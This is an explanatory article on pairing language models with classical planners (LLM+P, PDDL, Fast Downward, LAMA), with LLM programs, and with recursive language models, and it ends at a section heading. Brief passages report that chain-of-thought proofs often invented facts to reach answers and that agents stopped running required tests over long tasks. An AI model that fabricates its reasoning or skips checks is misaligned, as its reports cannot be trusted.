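# LLM programs and LLM+P: combining language models with classical programs and planners

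## Language models, classical planners and the planning problem

LLM programs and LLM+P are two ways of building a large language model (LLM) into conventional software. In an LLM program, ordinary code keeps track of a task and calls the model for individual steps. In LLM+P, the model translates a request into a formal language, and a separate search program, called a classical planner, works out what to do. The two are combined because planners come with guarantees but accept only formal input, while language models accept almost any request in plain English but with no guarantee that their output is right.

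### Model calls and long tasks

A large language model is a neural network trained to continue text, which it processes as tokens (words or pieces of words). A model call is a single request in which the model receives a prompt and returns text. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the prompt must contain everything the call needs beyond what the model learned in training, including the instructions and the state of the task so far. Chat applications appear to have a memory only because their software resends the earlier conversation with every new message. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can process in one call, including both prompt and reply. Windows now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, but the record of a long task can still exceed them.

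Output that is usually right is good enough for many purposes, because a person reads it and corrects occasional mistakes. Plans need to be more reliable because each step depends on the situation left by the earlier steps, so one bad step can spoil everything after it. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.99 and errors are independent, it gets 100 steps in a row right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, and 300 steps with probability about 5%. These figures are only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and a model may catch its own mistakes.

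*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the method, gives a small example with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The task is to rearrange a single tower of five blocks into two specified stacks, with at most one block directly on top of another. GPT-4 returned six moves. The first three are valid, but the fourth is not, because it puts block b2 on block b5, where b3 has been since the second move. The plan would have worked if the fourth move had put b2 on the table.

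Models have improved a great deal since then. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared language models with classical planners on 360 tasks, some with plans of more than a thousand steps. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks on its own, and the best classical planner solved 234. Gemini produced no valid plan for the other 115 tasks, and nothing in a model's reply reliably distinguishes a valid plan from a flawed one.

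### The planning problem

Planning here means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Liu and colleagues write a classical planning problem as a tuple, P = ⟨S, s_init, S_G, A, f⟩, with these parts:

- S is a finite set of states. A state describes the world at one moment by giving a value to each of a fixed set of variables.
- s_init is the initial state, one member of S.
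- S_G is the set of goal states, usually given as a list of conditions that must all hold.
- A is the set of actions.
- f is the transition function. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

Every action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen. A sequence of actions ⟨a_1, …, a_N⟩ is a plan if the preconditions of a_1 hold in the initial state, those of a_2 hold in the state that a_1 produces, and so on, and if the state after a_N is a goal state. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) also gives each action a cost, which is a non-negative integer. The cost of a plan is the sum of its actions' costs, so if every action costs 1, the lowest-cost plan is the shortest.

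The set of states S can be enormous. Helmert (2011), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, works through a postal example with two parcels, three cars and a truck on a map of seven locations. Each parcel can be at any of the seven locations or inside any of the four vehicles, so it has 11 possible positions. Two of the cars have four possible positions each, the third has three, and the truck has two. Multiplying the number of positions for both parcels and all four vehicles gives 11,616 states. With twelve parcels, the same map has about 300 trillion. Planners therefore start from a compact description of the rules and generate states as they go, never listing S in full.

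This approach goes back to STRIPS (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971), a problem solver that searches for a sequence of operators leading from an initial model of the world to one in which a goal is true. STRIPS did the planning for Shakey, the first general-purpose mobile robot that could reason about its own actions. Fikes and Nilsson later recalled that planning research kept using the STRIPS formulation for many years.

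### Blocks world in PDDL

The standard notation for such problems is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A committee wrote it for the first international planning competition in 1998 so that different planners could attempt the same problems. According to its manual, *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the language should express the "physics" of a domain and leave out advice on how to solve problems in it.

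The usual teaching example is blocks world, in which a robot arm moves blocks that stand on a table or on one another. The arm holds one block at a time. Chalmers' *4 Op-blocks world* has four actions: picking a block up from the table, putting it down there, stacking it on another block and unstacking it again. Here is the stacking action, with the variables renamed to make it easier to read:

```
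(:action stack
  :parameters   (?top ?base)
  :precondition (and (holding ?top) (clear ?base))
  :effect       (and (on ?top ?base)
                     (clear ?top)
                     (handempty)
                     (not (holding ?top))
                     (not (clear ?base))))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables, which a planner replaces with actual blocks. The arm can stack one block on another if it is holding the first and the second is clear (nothing is on it). Afterwards, the first block is on the second, the first is clear, and the hand is empty. The two lines with "not" remove the facts that the arm is holding the first block and that the second is clear. Any fact that the effects do not mention stays the same.

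This action belongs in the domain file, which states which actions exist, when each is allowed and what it changes. One domain file serves every blocks-world task. The problem file covers a single task, with its objects, starting situation and goal. Ewing and Greenwald (2026), in *Planning with PDDL*, a set of lecture notes from Brown University, use an example with three blocks. Adapted to the action above, it looks like this:

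```
(define (problem three-blocks)
  (:domain blocks)
  (:objects A B C)
  (:init (on A B) (ontable B) (ontable C)
         (clear A) (clear C) (handempty))
  (:goal (and (on C B) (on B A))))
```

Block A starts on top of block B, with block C beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with C on B and B on A. The shortest plan has six actions: unstack A from B, put A down, pick up B, stack B on A, pick up C, and stack C on B.

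Two conventions matter to any person or model writing these files. First, any fact missing from the initial state counts as false, so a forgotten line changes the problem without causing an error message. Second, as ANU's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* stresses, predicates such as `on` have no built-in meaning. The meaning of `on` depends entirely on the starting facts and on how the actions use and change them. Replacing `on` with a random string throughout both files does not affect a planner, but it may greatly affect a language model, which learned from text in which "on" has a meaning.

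### How a planner searches

Most leading planners search forward. They begin at the initial state and apply the allowed actions to obtain a set of new states. They then choose one of these, which is the difficult part, apply actions again, and continue until they reach a goal state. Planning is PSPACE-complete in general, so it is at least as hard as the well-known NP-complete problems, and no known method solves every task efficiently. Large tasks become feasible in practice with a heuristic, a quick estimate h(s) of how far state s is from the goal.

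One common way to get such an estimate is to solve an easier version of the task, in which actions add facts but never remove any. In the three-block example, the easier version needs five actions, one fewer than the real task. After the arm picks up A, it still counts as empty because nothing deletes that fact, so it never has to put A down. The planner FF, which dominated the early competitions, uses the length of a plan for the easier version, called a relaxed plan, as its heuristic. Ewing and Greenwald call this length a lower bound on the true distance, but that holds only for the shortest relaxed plan. Finding the shortest one is hard, so FF uses one that it can construct quickly.

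Many later planners build on Fast Downward, the planning system that Helmert describes. It first translates the PDDL files into a more compact form, which uses one variable for a parcel's location instead of a separate true-or-false fact for every place the parcel might be. This reduces the postal example from 35 true-or-false facts to six variables. Fast Downward then runs its search on the compact version. It won the classical track of the 2004 competition.

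LAMA extends Fast Downward with landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan. To get C onto B, for instance, the arm must at some moment hold C. LAMA favours states that have already passed many landmarks and combines this count with a version of the FF heuristic. It begins with a greedy search, which always continues from the state with the lowest estimate, in order to find some plan quickly. After that it looks for cheaper plans with a method called weighted A\*, which continues from the state with the lowest value of

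f′ = w · h + g,

where g is the cost of the actions so far and w is a weight. A large w puts most of the trust in the heuristic and makes for a fast search. LAMA lowers w step by step, so that cost counts for more, and restarts each time it finds a better plan.

LAMA won the satisficing track of the 2008 competition. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, although that track also gave credit for low-cost ones. When Richter and Westphal later analysed their planner, they found that the FF heuristic performed significantly worse when it took action costs into account than when it ignored them.

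The International Planning Competition has supplied most of the field's benchmarks since 1998. Its classical track has had separate divisions for optimal and satisficing planners since 2004. *The 2023 International Planning Competition* (Taitler, Alford and colleagues, 2024) reports that planners in both divisions had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task that year. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) ran 29 planners from the competition's history on modern computers and a common set of tasks. The best planner from 1998 solved 42 tasks, the 2008 version of LAMA solved 644, and the best planner from 2023 solved 953. LAMA still came fourth of 22 in the satisficing division in 2023, and researchers often compare language models with it.

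### What the guarantees cover

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, and optimal if every plan it returns minimizes a given measure, such as the number of actions. Most classical planners are sound and complete, and some are also optimal.

Completeness is a limited guarantee because it doesn't restrict how long a planner may take. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, LAMA solved 204 of 360 tasks with a limit of half an hour per task. It would solve the rest given unlimited time and memory, but a kitchen robot needs a plan sooner than that. Soundness is more useful in practice. A sound planner that runs out of time returns no plan, and the surrounding software can respond to that, whereas a language model that fails will often return a plan that looks fine.

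A validator can reduce this difference. In *VAL*, Howey, Long and Fox (2004) describe the tool that most researchers use, which they first built to check several thousand plans from the third competition. For a classical plan, VAL applies the actions in order, checks each one's preconditions, and tests at the end whether the goal holds. This is far easier than finding the plan. If someone rewrote GPT-4's six moves as PDDL actions, a validator would stop at the move of b2 onto b5, because b5 is not clear. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan from their language models through VAL and discarded those that failed. A model combined with a validator is sound in this sense, but still not complete.

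These guarantees hold only for the problem as described in the two PDDL files. They assume a finite world that only the planner's own actions can change. *Deterministic Representation and Acting* (Nau, 2025) also lists the assumptions that there are no simultaneous actions, no explicit time and no uncertainty. Competition tasks in the classical track are fully observable too, so the planner starts with every relevant fact. A real gripper sometimes drops a block, and people move things while the robot is looking elsewhere. Even when nothing goes wrong, "stack B on A" doesn't specify how the arm should move, which is a problem for task and motion planning.

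The rules also have to be right, and mistakes are easy to make. For example, the pick-up action in Ewing and Greenwald's notes fails to specify that a held block is no longer clear. The arm can then hold B while B still counts as clear, which satisfies both preconditions for stacking B on B. A plan could therefore put a block on top of itself, and a validator using the same file would accept it.

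### Two ways to combine them

Suppose that someone asks a robot, in ordinary English, to rebuild a tower of blocks. An LLM program would use a loop. The code stores the current arrangement, puts it into a prompt together with the goal, and prompts the model for one move. It then checks that the move is legal, updates the arrangement and makes the next call. Each prompt stays short however long the task becomes, and the model does not have to track the blocks from one call to the next because the code records their positions. But the model still chooses the moves, which can be legal but poor, and a series of them may never reach the goal.

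LLM+P divides the work differently. A human expert writes the domain file in advance. The model turns the request into a problem file, a planner such as Fast Downward searches for a plan, and then either the model translates the plan into English or software passes it to the robot's controls. The model doesn't choose any of the moves, but it can make mistakes in the problem file. If it leaves out a block or misstates the goal, the planner will return a correct plan for a different task from the one requested.

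## Programs that call a language model for each step

A loop that rebuilds a tower of blocks by prompting a model for one move at a time is a small LLM program. Schlag, Sukhbaatar and colleagues named this way of building software and described it in general terms in *Large Language Model Programs* (2023). The surrounding code, in Python for example, gives each model call only the information its step needs. The programmer keeps splitting the task into smaller problems until a single model call can solve each one.

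### Where the state is kept

A language model can also use ordinary software without being part of an LLM program. In tool use, the model writes a request, such as a sum for a calculator, and the surrounding software adds the result to the text, which the model then continues. That text is the only record of the task, so the model has to work out from it which steps are done and which remain, whereas in an LLM program the code keeps that record.

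Schlag and colleagues wanted to avoid two weaknesses of the models of their time. If a single prompt explained several steps of a procedure, the examples for one step could interfere with another and hurt performance. Models also learned procedures poorly from examples. The paper cites an experiment by Cem Anil and colleagues, who trained models of up to 64 billion parameters on a variant of the parity problem (whether a string contains an odd number of ones). Accuracy dropped sharply on strings only slightly longer or shorter than those in training, whereas a Python loop works for any length.

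### Answering questions from many documents

The example program in the paper answers yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, a dataset in which each question requires several facts. One question is whether sunlight can reach the deepest part of the Black Sea, which is easy to answer once you know that the sea is about 2 kilometres deep and that sunlight penetrates about 1 kilometre. Schlag and colleagues used the about 918 questions that come with Wikipedia paragraphs supporting every step of the reasoning, and mixed in paragraphs from unrelated questions. They used OPT-175B, which Meta released in 2022, without further training. Even a handful of paragraphs would not fit in its context window, so the program first has to choose which ones to use.

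A straightforward way to choose paragraphs is to give the model the question and one paragraph at a time, and ask it to answer yes or no to whether the paragraph is relevant. On 300 such pairs, half of them relevant, OPT-175B scored 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. Three alternatives, including two models trained to follow instructions, scored between 56% and 62%.

The second attempt did without the yes-or-no prompt. A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and a relevant paragraph should make the question that follows it more probable. For each paragraph P, the program computes the average negative log-likelihood of the question Q,

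nll(Q | P) = −log p(Q | P) / length(Q),

and puts the paragraphs with the lowest values first. In a test with 100 paragraphs per question, of which one was relevant, the relevant paragraph came first 79% of the time and was in the top five 93% of the time. A random order would put it first 1% of the time. OPT-175B had barely beaten chance when prompted for a verdict, yet its probabilities contained the information. The code could read them directly, whereas the model has no access to them when it writes a reply.

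The second part of the program builds a chain of reasoning one step at a time, with a single paragraph in the prompt for each step. Because different steps need different paragraphs, the program searches over the choice of paragraph. In simplified form:

```
chains = [[question]]
finished = []
while len(finished) < 4:
    chain = remove_best(chains)
    for paragraph in selected_paragraphs:
        longer = chain + [next_step(chain, paragraph)]
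        if gives_answer(longer):
            finished.append(longer)
        else:
            chains.append(longer)
```

Here `next_step` is the model call. The program keeps its state in the lists `chains` and `finished`, which the model never receives because each prompt contains only one chain and one paragraph. If a chain reaches the maximum number of steps without an answer, the program compares the likelihoods of a fixed "yes" and a fixed "no".

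One question was whether the members of the band The Police could make lawful arrests. The model first listed the members, using a paragraph about the band in its prompt. It then wrote that they are not police officers. In the third step, the prompt included a paragraph about powers of arrest, and the model wrote the conclusion that the members could not make lawful arrests.

The search depends on how `remove_best` ranks the chains. Schlag and colleagues first ranked them by the average negative log-likelihood of their steps, which favours the most probable chain. This had a flaw: a sentence copied from the paragraph is extremely probable, so the search rewarded copying and drifted away from the question. They then scored each step S by two differences:

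Δ_P = nll(S | Q, P) − nll(S | Q)

Δ_Q = nll(S | Q, P) − nll(S | P)

Δ_P compares the step with and without the paragraph. It penalizes steps that the model would have written without the paragraph, which are more likely to be invented. Δ_Q compares the step with and without the question and penalizes steps that follow from the paragraph regardless of the question. The program expands the chain with the lowest sum of the two.

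Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a copied sentence has an nll of 0.2 given both the question and the paragraph, 0.2 given the paragraph alone and 3.0 given the question alone. Its differences are −2.8 and 0, which add up to −2.8. A useful inference might have an nll of 1.0 given both, 3.0 given the paragraph alone and 2.5 given the question alone. Its differences are −1.5 and −2.0, which add up to −3.5. The copied sentence would place higher in the first ranking, and the inference would place higher in the second.

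| OPT-175B with | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A direct answer | 50.3% |
| Chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer) | 60.1% |
| Tree search, ranked by likelihood | 66.0% |
| Tree search, ranked by Δ_P + Δ_Q | 66.4% |
| The necessary facts supplied in the prompt | 81.3% |

The search beat chain of thought by about six percentage points. The more elaborate ranking contributed 0.4 points of that, or roughly four questions. Schlag and colleagues did not run chain of thought with the same evidence paragraphs, so some or all of the gain may come from the evidence rather than the search. They also tested the search on its own, with paragraphs that contained the necessary information, and did not report accuracy for the two parts together.

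These results come from a 2022 model that followed instructions poorly. A current model can take all 100 paragraphs in one prompt, so a task of this size no longer requires this program, though the general method remains more relevant than this example.

### Other programs of the period

Similar programs existed before the term "LLM program". In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used versions of GPT-3 with a context of 2,048 tokens to summarize whole novels. Fixed code cuts the book into chunks, and the model summarizes each one. The code then joins the summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group. This repeats until one summary remains. Each prompt also includes earlier summaries from the same level, to give the model context for later passages. Unlike Schlag and colleagues, Wu and colleagues trained the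 model for its task, using human examples and judgements. They designed the method partly to let people check a summary quickly without having read the book.

*LAMBADA* (Kazemi, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses a procedure from classical AI to decide whether a set of facts and if-then rules in English proves a statement, disproves it or leaves it open. The program works backwards from the statement. It finds a rule that would settle the statement and turns the rule's conditions into new statements to prove, repeating this until it reaches known facts or a depth limit. Code handles the recursion and makes four kinds of model call, which check a statement against the facts, select rules, list a rule's conditions, and determine whether a rule confirms or contradicts the statement.

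*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave the model a larger role. A person writes one prompt with worked examples of how to split a type of task. The model follows these examples to generate the next sub-question and name a handler for it, and ordinary code passes the question to that handler. The handler may be another prompt, a further decomposition or a conventional function such as a document search. Later systems let the model choose how to split the task.

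A mathematical description of all these programs comes from Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*. They treat each model call as drawing a random string, so that a whole program defines a probability distribution over strings. If a program generates a line of reasoning T and then an answer A to a question Q, the probability of the answer is

p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | Q, T) · p(T | Q).

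The sum covers every possible line of reasoning, so no program can compute it exactly. Ordinary chain of thought replaces the sum with a single T. Sampling several and taking the most common answer (voting) gives a better approximation. In a small experiment by Dohan and colleagues, a 137-billion-parameter model played both sides of Twenty Questions, and the guesser succeeded in 29% of tasks.

### Testing steps, handling length and reading traces

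Schlag and colleagues argue that developers can test each step of an LLM program separately, that these programs extend to longer inputs, and that people can follow what the programs do. Their work supports the first claim, since the test on 300 pairs showed that the yes-or-no prompt was nearly useless before anything else depended on it. Kazemi and colleagues likewise measured the four kinds of call in LAMBADA separately. Rule selection was the weakest, and fact checking improved from 94% to almost perfect when the program let the model pick a second fact.

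*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought, a research organization that was developing an AI research assistant, improved such programs step by step. A developer starts with a simple program, runs it on cases with known answers, finds the step responsible for each failure, improves that step and repeats the process. To find the faulty steps, the team built ICE, an open-source tool that records every call in a program and displays the calls as a tree, with the prompt and output of each.

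One task was to read a report of a clinical trial, determine whether the trial used a placebo, and describe the placebo if it did. The first version classified 71% of trials correctly and described 25% of the placebos correctly. In all 14 misclassified trials, the paragraph-selection step had missed the clearest passage. Examining every paragraph and combining the results raised classification accuracy to 98%, and better paragraph selection raised description accuracy to 65%. The test sets were small, with 48 trials for classification and 20 for description.

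A step that passes its own test may still fail inside the program, because its input there comes from other steps. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when summarizing books. At the higher levels, the model summarized its own summaries, which differed after each round of training from the ones it had trained on. The finished summaries were as good as human ones for about 5% of books and often omitted important details. Later calls that combine summaries cannot recover a detail that the model left out of a chunk's summary.

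The clearest evidence on longer inputs comes from a toy task in Khot and colleagues' work: taking the letter at a given position in each of several words and joining the letters. Their prompts had examples with three words. On lists of four and five words, the program's accuracy stayed close to 100%, while chain of thought became less accurate, even when a single prompt spelled out the same procedure. However, the code guarantees only that a loop visits every word or paragraph, not that the model handles each one correctly. A ranking that puts the right paragraph first 79% of the time among 100 may do worse among 10,000.

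Splitting long texts can still improve results, even with larger context windows. *XFlow* (2026) includes results on CorpusQA, a test of reasoning over long documents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 57.8% on its own and 74.8% as part of XpandA, a multi-agent system for long texts. The gain was smaller for Qwen3.5-9B, which went from 54.7% to 59.3%.

As for interpretability, Kazemi and colleagues took 50 problems that chain of thought had answered correctly, checked the reasoning by hand, and found that only 28% of the proofs were valid. In many of the others, the model had invented facts or rules that gave it a shortcut to the right answer. LAMBADA's proofs were mostly valid. Each of its steps handles only a small part of the problem, which leaves less opportunity for such shortcuts. Having the model write the proof backwards in a single prompt produced worse proofs than ordinary chain of thought.

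Traces can also reveal a programmer's mistaken assumptions about which parts of a program help. The placebo program had two branches. One imitated how the researchers read a paper, by identifying the groups of patients and asking whether any received a placebo. The other simply checked each paragraph. ICE showed that nearly all of the improvement came from the second branch. Such a trace records each call's input and output, but the computation inside the call remains opaque.

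### Someone has to know the procedure

Schlag and colleagues acknowledge the main drawback: the programmer must understand the right procedure for the task, and the model must then follow it. Reppert and colleagues tried replacing their placebo program with a few keyword rules, such as looking for "open-label" and then for "placebo". The rules used no language model and classified 94% of trials correctly, against 98% for the full program. When describing the placebo, however, the rules were right only 10% of the time, against 65% for the program. An LLM program is most useful when a person can state the procedure but the steps require an understanding of language that is hard to put into rules.

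The right size of step also depends on the model. When Kazemi and colleagues replaced their 540-billion-parameter model with a 62-billion-parameter one, fact checking and rule selection became much less accurate, and they suggested splitting those steps further for smaller models. They expected stronger models to need fewer and larger steps. If so, a program written for one model may use more steps than a stronger model needs, and each extra call adds delay and expense.

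*Deep Research Agents* (2025), a survey of systems that search for and synthesize information, notes that fixed pipelines generalize poorly because each distinct task needs its own. According to *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025), developers must also keep revising the code of such a pipeline, whereas they can redirect a more autonomous system in plain English.

### Fixed pipelines and agents

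Developers now usually call a program with predetermined steps a workflow, and they call a system an agent if the model repeatedly decides what to do next. An agent typically keeps much of its state in the text it is processing, as in tool use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends starting with a workflow and moving to an agent only when the task requires open-ended decisions. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) makes a similar case for assigning customs codes to goods. It argues that when the stages are stable and known in advance, fixing them gives less variable results, easier debugging and better control of costs.

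Workflows had an early success in software repair. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a system called Agentless fixed bugs more effectively than agents that planned their own work. Agentless always followed the same three stages: finding the faulty code, repairing it and validating the repair. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) notes that this approach struggles with problems that need several rounds of changes, each building on the last. The paper also reports that a model was easier to train as an agent if it had first learned the fixed stages.

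Results are mixed for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents and adds them to the prompt. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compared a fixed pipeline with an agent that decided when and how to search. The agent was better at rewriting queries and, in well-defined domains, at recognizing what the user wanted. The pipeline was more reliable in broad or noisy domains, and its separate ranking step was better at picking the most useful documents. The agent cost up to 3.6 times as much as the pipeline.

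Adding calls does not always help. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) tested general-purpose schemes that use several calls where one might do. In one comparison, a single call gave the right answer 93.0% of the time. Having the model criticize and revise its answer raised this to 95.0%, a difference well within the margin of error, and doubled the tokens used per correct answer. These schemes do not split a task into parts, so the result is not evidence against decomposition, but it suggests that extra calls improve little when a strong model can already do the task in one.

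An agent can also work inside a program that enforces a few rules. *XFlow* applies this to SWE-bench Verified, where an agent fixes real software problems and a separate test checks the result. An agent may stop following instructions in its prompt, such as to run the relevant tests, after many steps. When the rules were written as executable code around the agent, the share of problems solved rose from 77.4% to 79.8%. The gain is modest, and the starting score shows that a recent model can solve most of the problems when it largely chooses its own steps.

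Companies have tended to use fixed workflows. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed developers of 86 systems in use or on trial. They call all of these systems agents, but 16 of the 20 teams had defined the sequence of steps in advance. One system for insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, but the model decides how to complete each stage. In the survey, 68% of the systems ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Teams said they chose these limits for control and reliability.

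The study covers April to November 2025, and the developers came mostly from the researchers' networks. It shows which approaches teams trusted with that year's models, but it doesn't show that workflows perform better. It also found that workflows can be tied to a particular model, since some teams kept old models running because new ones broke their prompts and tests.

### Tuning the prompts automatically

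Much of the labour in an LLM program goes into wording its prompts. Dohan and colleagues hoped in 2022 that a common framework would allow software to choose prompts according to how well the whole program performs. DSPy, an open-source framework, does this. The programmer declares what goes into a step and what should come out, for example:

```
judge = dspy.Predict("question, paragraph -> relevant: bool")
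```

This line contains no instructions for judging relevance. As *Is It Time To Treat Prompts As Code?* (2025) explains, DSPy generates the prompt from the description and can then try different instructions and worked examples. This requires test cases and a metric, a function that scores the program's output.

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) describes two of the methods DSPy offers for this search. MIPROv2 proposes several instructions and sets of examples for each step. Trying every combination would take too many model calls, so MIPROv2 builds a statistical model of which combinations are likely to score well and tests those. Tuning instructions and examples together tends to work better than tuning either alone.

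*GEPA* (2025) introduces the other method, which uses more information from each run. It runs the program on a small batch of cases and records the intermediate outputs. It then picks one step and gives a language model that step's current prompt, the record, the score and any feedback. The model diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new prompt. GEPA keeps a varied pool of candidates, including prompts that do best on only some of the cases, so that the search does not end too early on one prompt with a good average score.

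*KISS Sorcar* (2026), which describes an AI assistant that uses GEPA, cites reported results on six tasks, where GEPA beat MIPROv2 by more than 10%. On these tasks, GEPA also beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, by up to 20 percentage points, with as few as 1/35 of the trial runs.

Few developers of deployed systems had adopted prompt optimizers by late 2025. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 9% used one, while 79% wrote prompts by hand or with some help from a language model. Of the 20 teams they interviewed, one had explored automatic optimization. The others preferred methods that they could understand and change quickly. An optimizer also needs a set of test cases with expected outputs, which 15 of the 20 teams did not have. Prompt optimizers change only the prompts, so a programmer still has to decide what the steps are and how they fit together.

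## Language models that break up a problem and call themselves

A programmer can also let the language model choose the steps. The surrounding code then contains no procedure for the task, only a general way for the model to start further model calls and use their results. Schlag and colleagues acknowledged that LLM programs have the drawback of requiring somebody to know the right procedure, and this approach removes that requirement. However, nobody can test the steps beforehand, and the model may split a problem badly or make thousands of calls when ten would be enough.

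### From lists of sub-questions to programs

In least-to-most prompting, an early method of this kind, the model first writes a list of simpler questions and then answers them in order, with the earlier answers in the prompt. In ADaPT (as-needed decomposition and planning), the model attempts a task and splits it only if the attempt fails. It handles each part the same way. With THREAD, a model can start copies of itself while generating text and then use their answers to continue.

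Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) point out in *Recursive Language Models* that methods such as THREAD cannot handle an input longer than the model's context window. They also discuss DisCIPL, in which the model writes a program that contains model calls. Because the model writes the program in a single attempt, it cannot correct a mistake after seeing what the program does.

### The algorithm, line by line

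A recursive language model (RLM) is a language model inside a loop that lets it write and run code in many short turns. From the outside it works like an ordinary model, since text goes in and text comes out. In simplified form, the loop that Zhang and colleagues propose looks like this:

```
session = start_python(prompt=P)
session.add_function(sub_call)
history = [describe(session)]
while True:
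    code = model(history)
    printed = session.run(code)
    history += [code, shorten(printed)]
    if session.has("Final"):
        return session.get("Final")
```

The first line stores the user's prompt P as a variable in a Python session. The second adds a function, `sub_call`, that lets code in the session call a model. The third starts the history, which is all that the main model receives. At this point the history contains only a short description of the session, which gives the prompt's length, its opening and how to access parts of it.

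In each turn of the loop, the model receives the history and writes Python code. The session runs the code and keeps all its variables for later turns. If the code prints something, only a shortened version goes into the history. The full replies from sub-calls stay in variables, so the history grows slowly even if the code has processed millions of words. The loop ends when the code sets a variable called `Final`, whose value is the answer.

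The history grows with each turn, which limits the number of turns. If each turn adds at most c tokens and the context window holds K tokens, the loop can run for about K/c turns. GPT-5 has a window of 272,000 tokens, so at 2,000 tokens per turn (a made-up figure) it could run for about 136 turns. Each turn can start any number of sub-calls.

One test question asked who had won a beauty pageant at a festival named after a vegetable stew. The prompt included 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens, about 30 times what GPT-5 can process in one call. GPT-5 first wrote code that searched the documents for words such as "festival" and for names of dishes it guessed might be the stew. One match looked promising, so its code passed that document to a sub-call, which returned a name. The model then used two more sub-calls to check the details and returned the right answer. The run cost about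 8 cents.

A question that concerns every line of the prompt needs a loop. Here is a simplified version of code that a model might write to sort a long list of questions by the type of answer they require:

```
lines = prompt.split("\n")
labels = []
for i in range(0, len(lines), 100):
    batch = "\n".join(lines[i:i+100])
    reply = sub_call("Label each question:\n" + batch)
    labels += reply.split("\n")
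```

The programmer who built the RLM did not write this loop, choose the batch size or decide that labelling was the right first step.

### Differences from an agent with sub-calls

An ordinary agent may also be able to run code and start sub-agents. Zhang and colleagues name three design choices that distinguish an RLM from such an agent.

- **The prompt is a variable.** An ordinary agent receives the prompt in its context window, so the prompt has to fit there. When the window fills up, the agent typically replaces older text with a summary, which is known as compaction and can lose details that matter later.
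- **The answer is a variable too.** An agent writes its final answer directly, which limits the length of the answer to what the model can write in one go. An RLM can assemble a much longer answer from many pieces.
- **Code makes the sub-calls.** An agent writes out the instructions for each sub-agent individually, so it can start only a few. An RLM can write a short loop that makes a call for every line of the prompt, or even for every pair of lines.

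The third choice matters most for tasks in which the amount of work grows with the length of the input.

### Scores at different recursion depths

Recursion depth is how many levels of calls can be nested. At depth 0, the model can use the Python session but cannot make sub-calls. At depth 1, it can make sub-calls, which are ordinary model calls. At depth 2, a sub-call can itself be an RLM with its own Python session and sub-calls.

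Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open-weight model, and GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini handling GPT-5's sub-calls. Two of their benchmarks have very long inputs. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about software repositories, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers require several documents out of 1,000. The other two use lists of general-knowledge questions, each with a date and a user number. In OOLONG, the model must work out what type of answer each question requires and then compare totals. In OOLONG-Pairs, it must list every pair of users who meet some condition, such as both having asked about a number or a place. The score for OOLONG-Pairs is F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong pairs.

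| | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
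| RLM, depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 scores 0.1 on its own, 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3. The inputs have 32,000 tokens and fit easily in its window, so length alone does not explain the plain model's failure. However, more than half of the improvement already appears at depth 0, where there are no sub-calls. Once every question has a label, two nested loops can produce thousands of pairs that the model would otherwise have to write out one by one. Sub-calls improve the labels, because without them the model has to rely on rough rules such as keywords.

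The value of sub-calls is clearer on OOLONG. GPT-5 scored lower at depth 0 than on its own, but gained 20 points at depth 1. Going deeper added at most 2 more points, or one question out of 50. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, so its scores are also imprecise.

Recursion is not always the best way to handle a long input. On BrowseComp-Plus, OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 with GPT-5 when it had the documents in a file, slightly more than any of the RLMs, but it scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs.

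### Why depth hurt Qwen3-Coder

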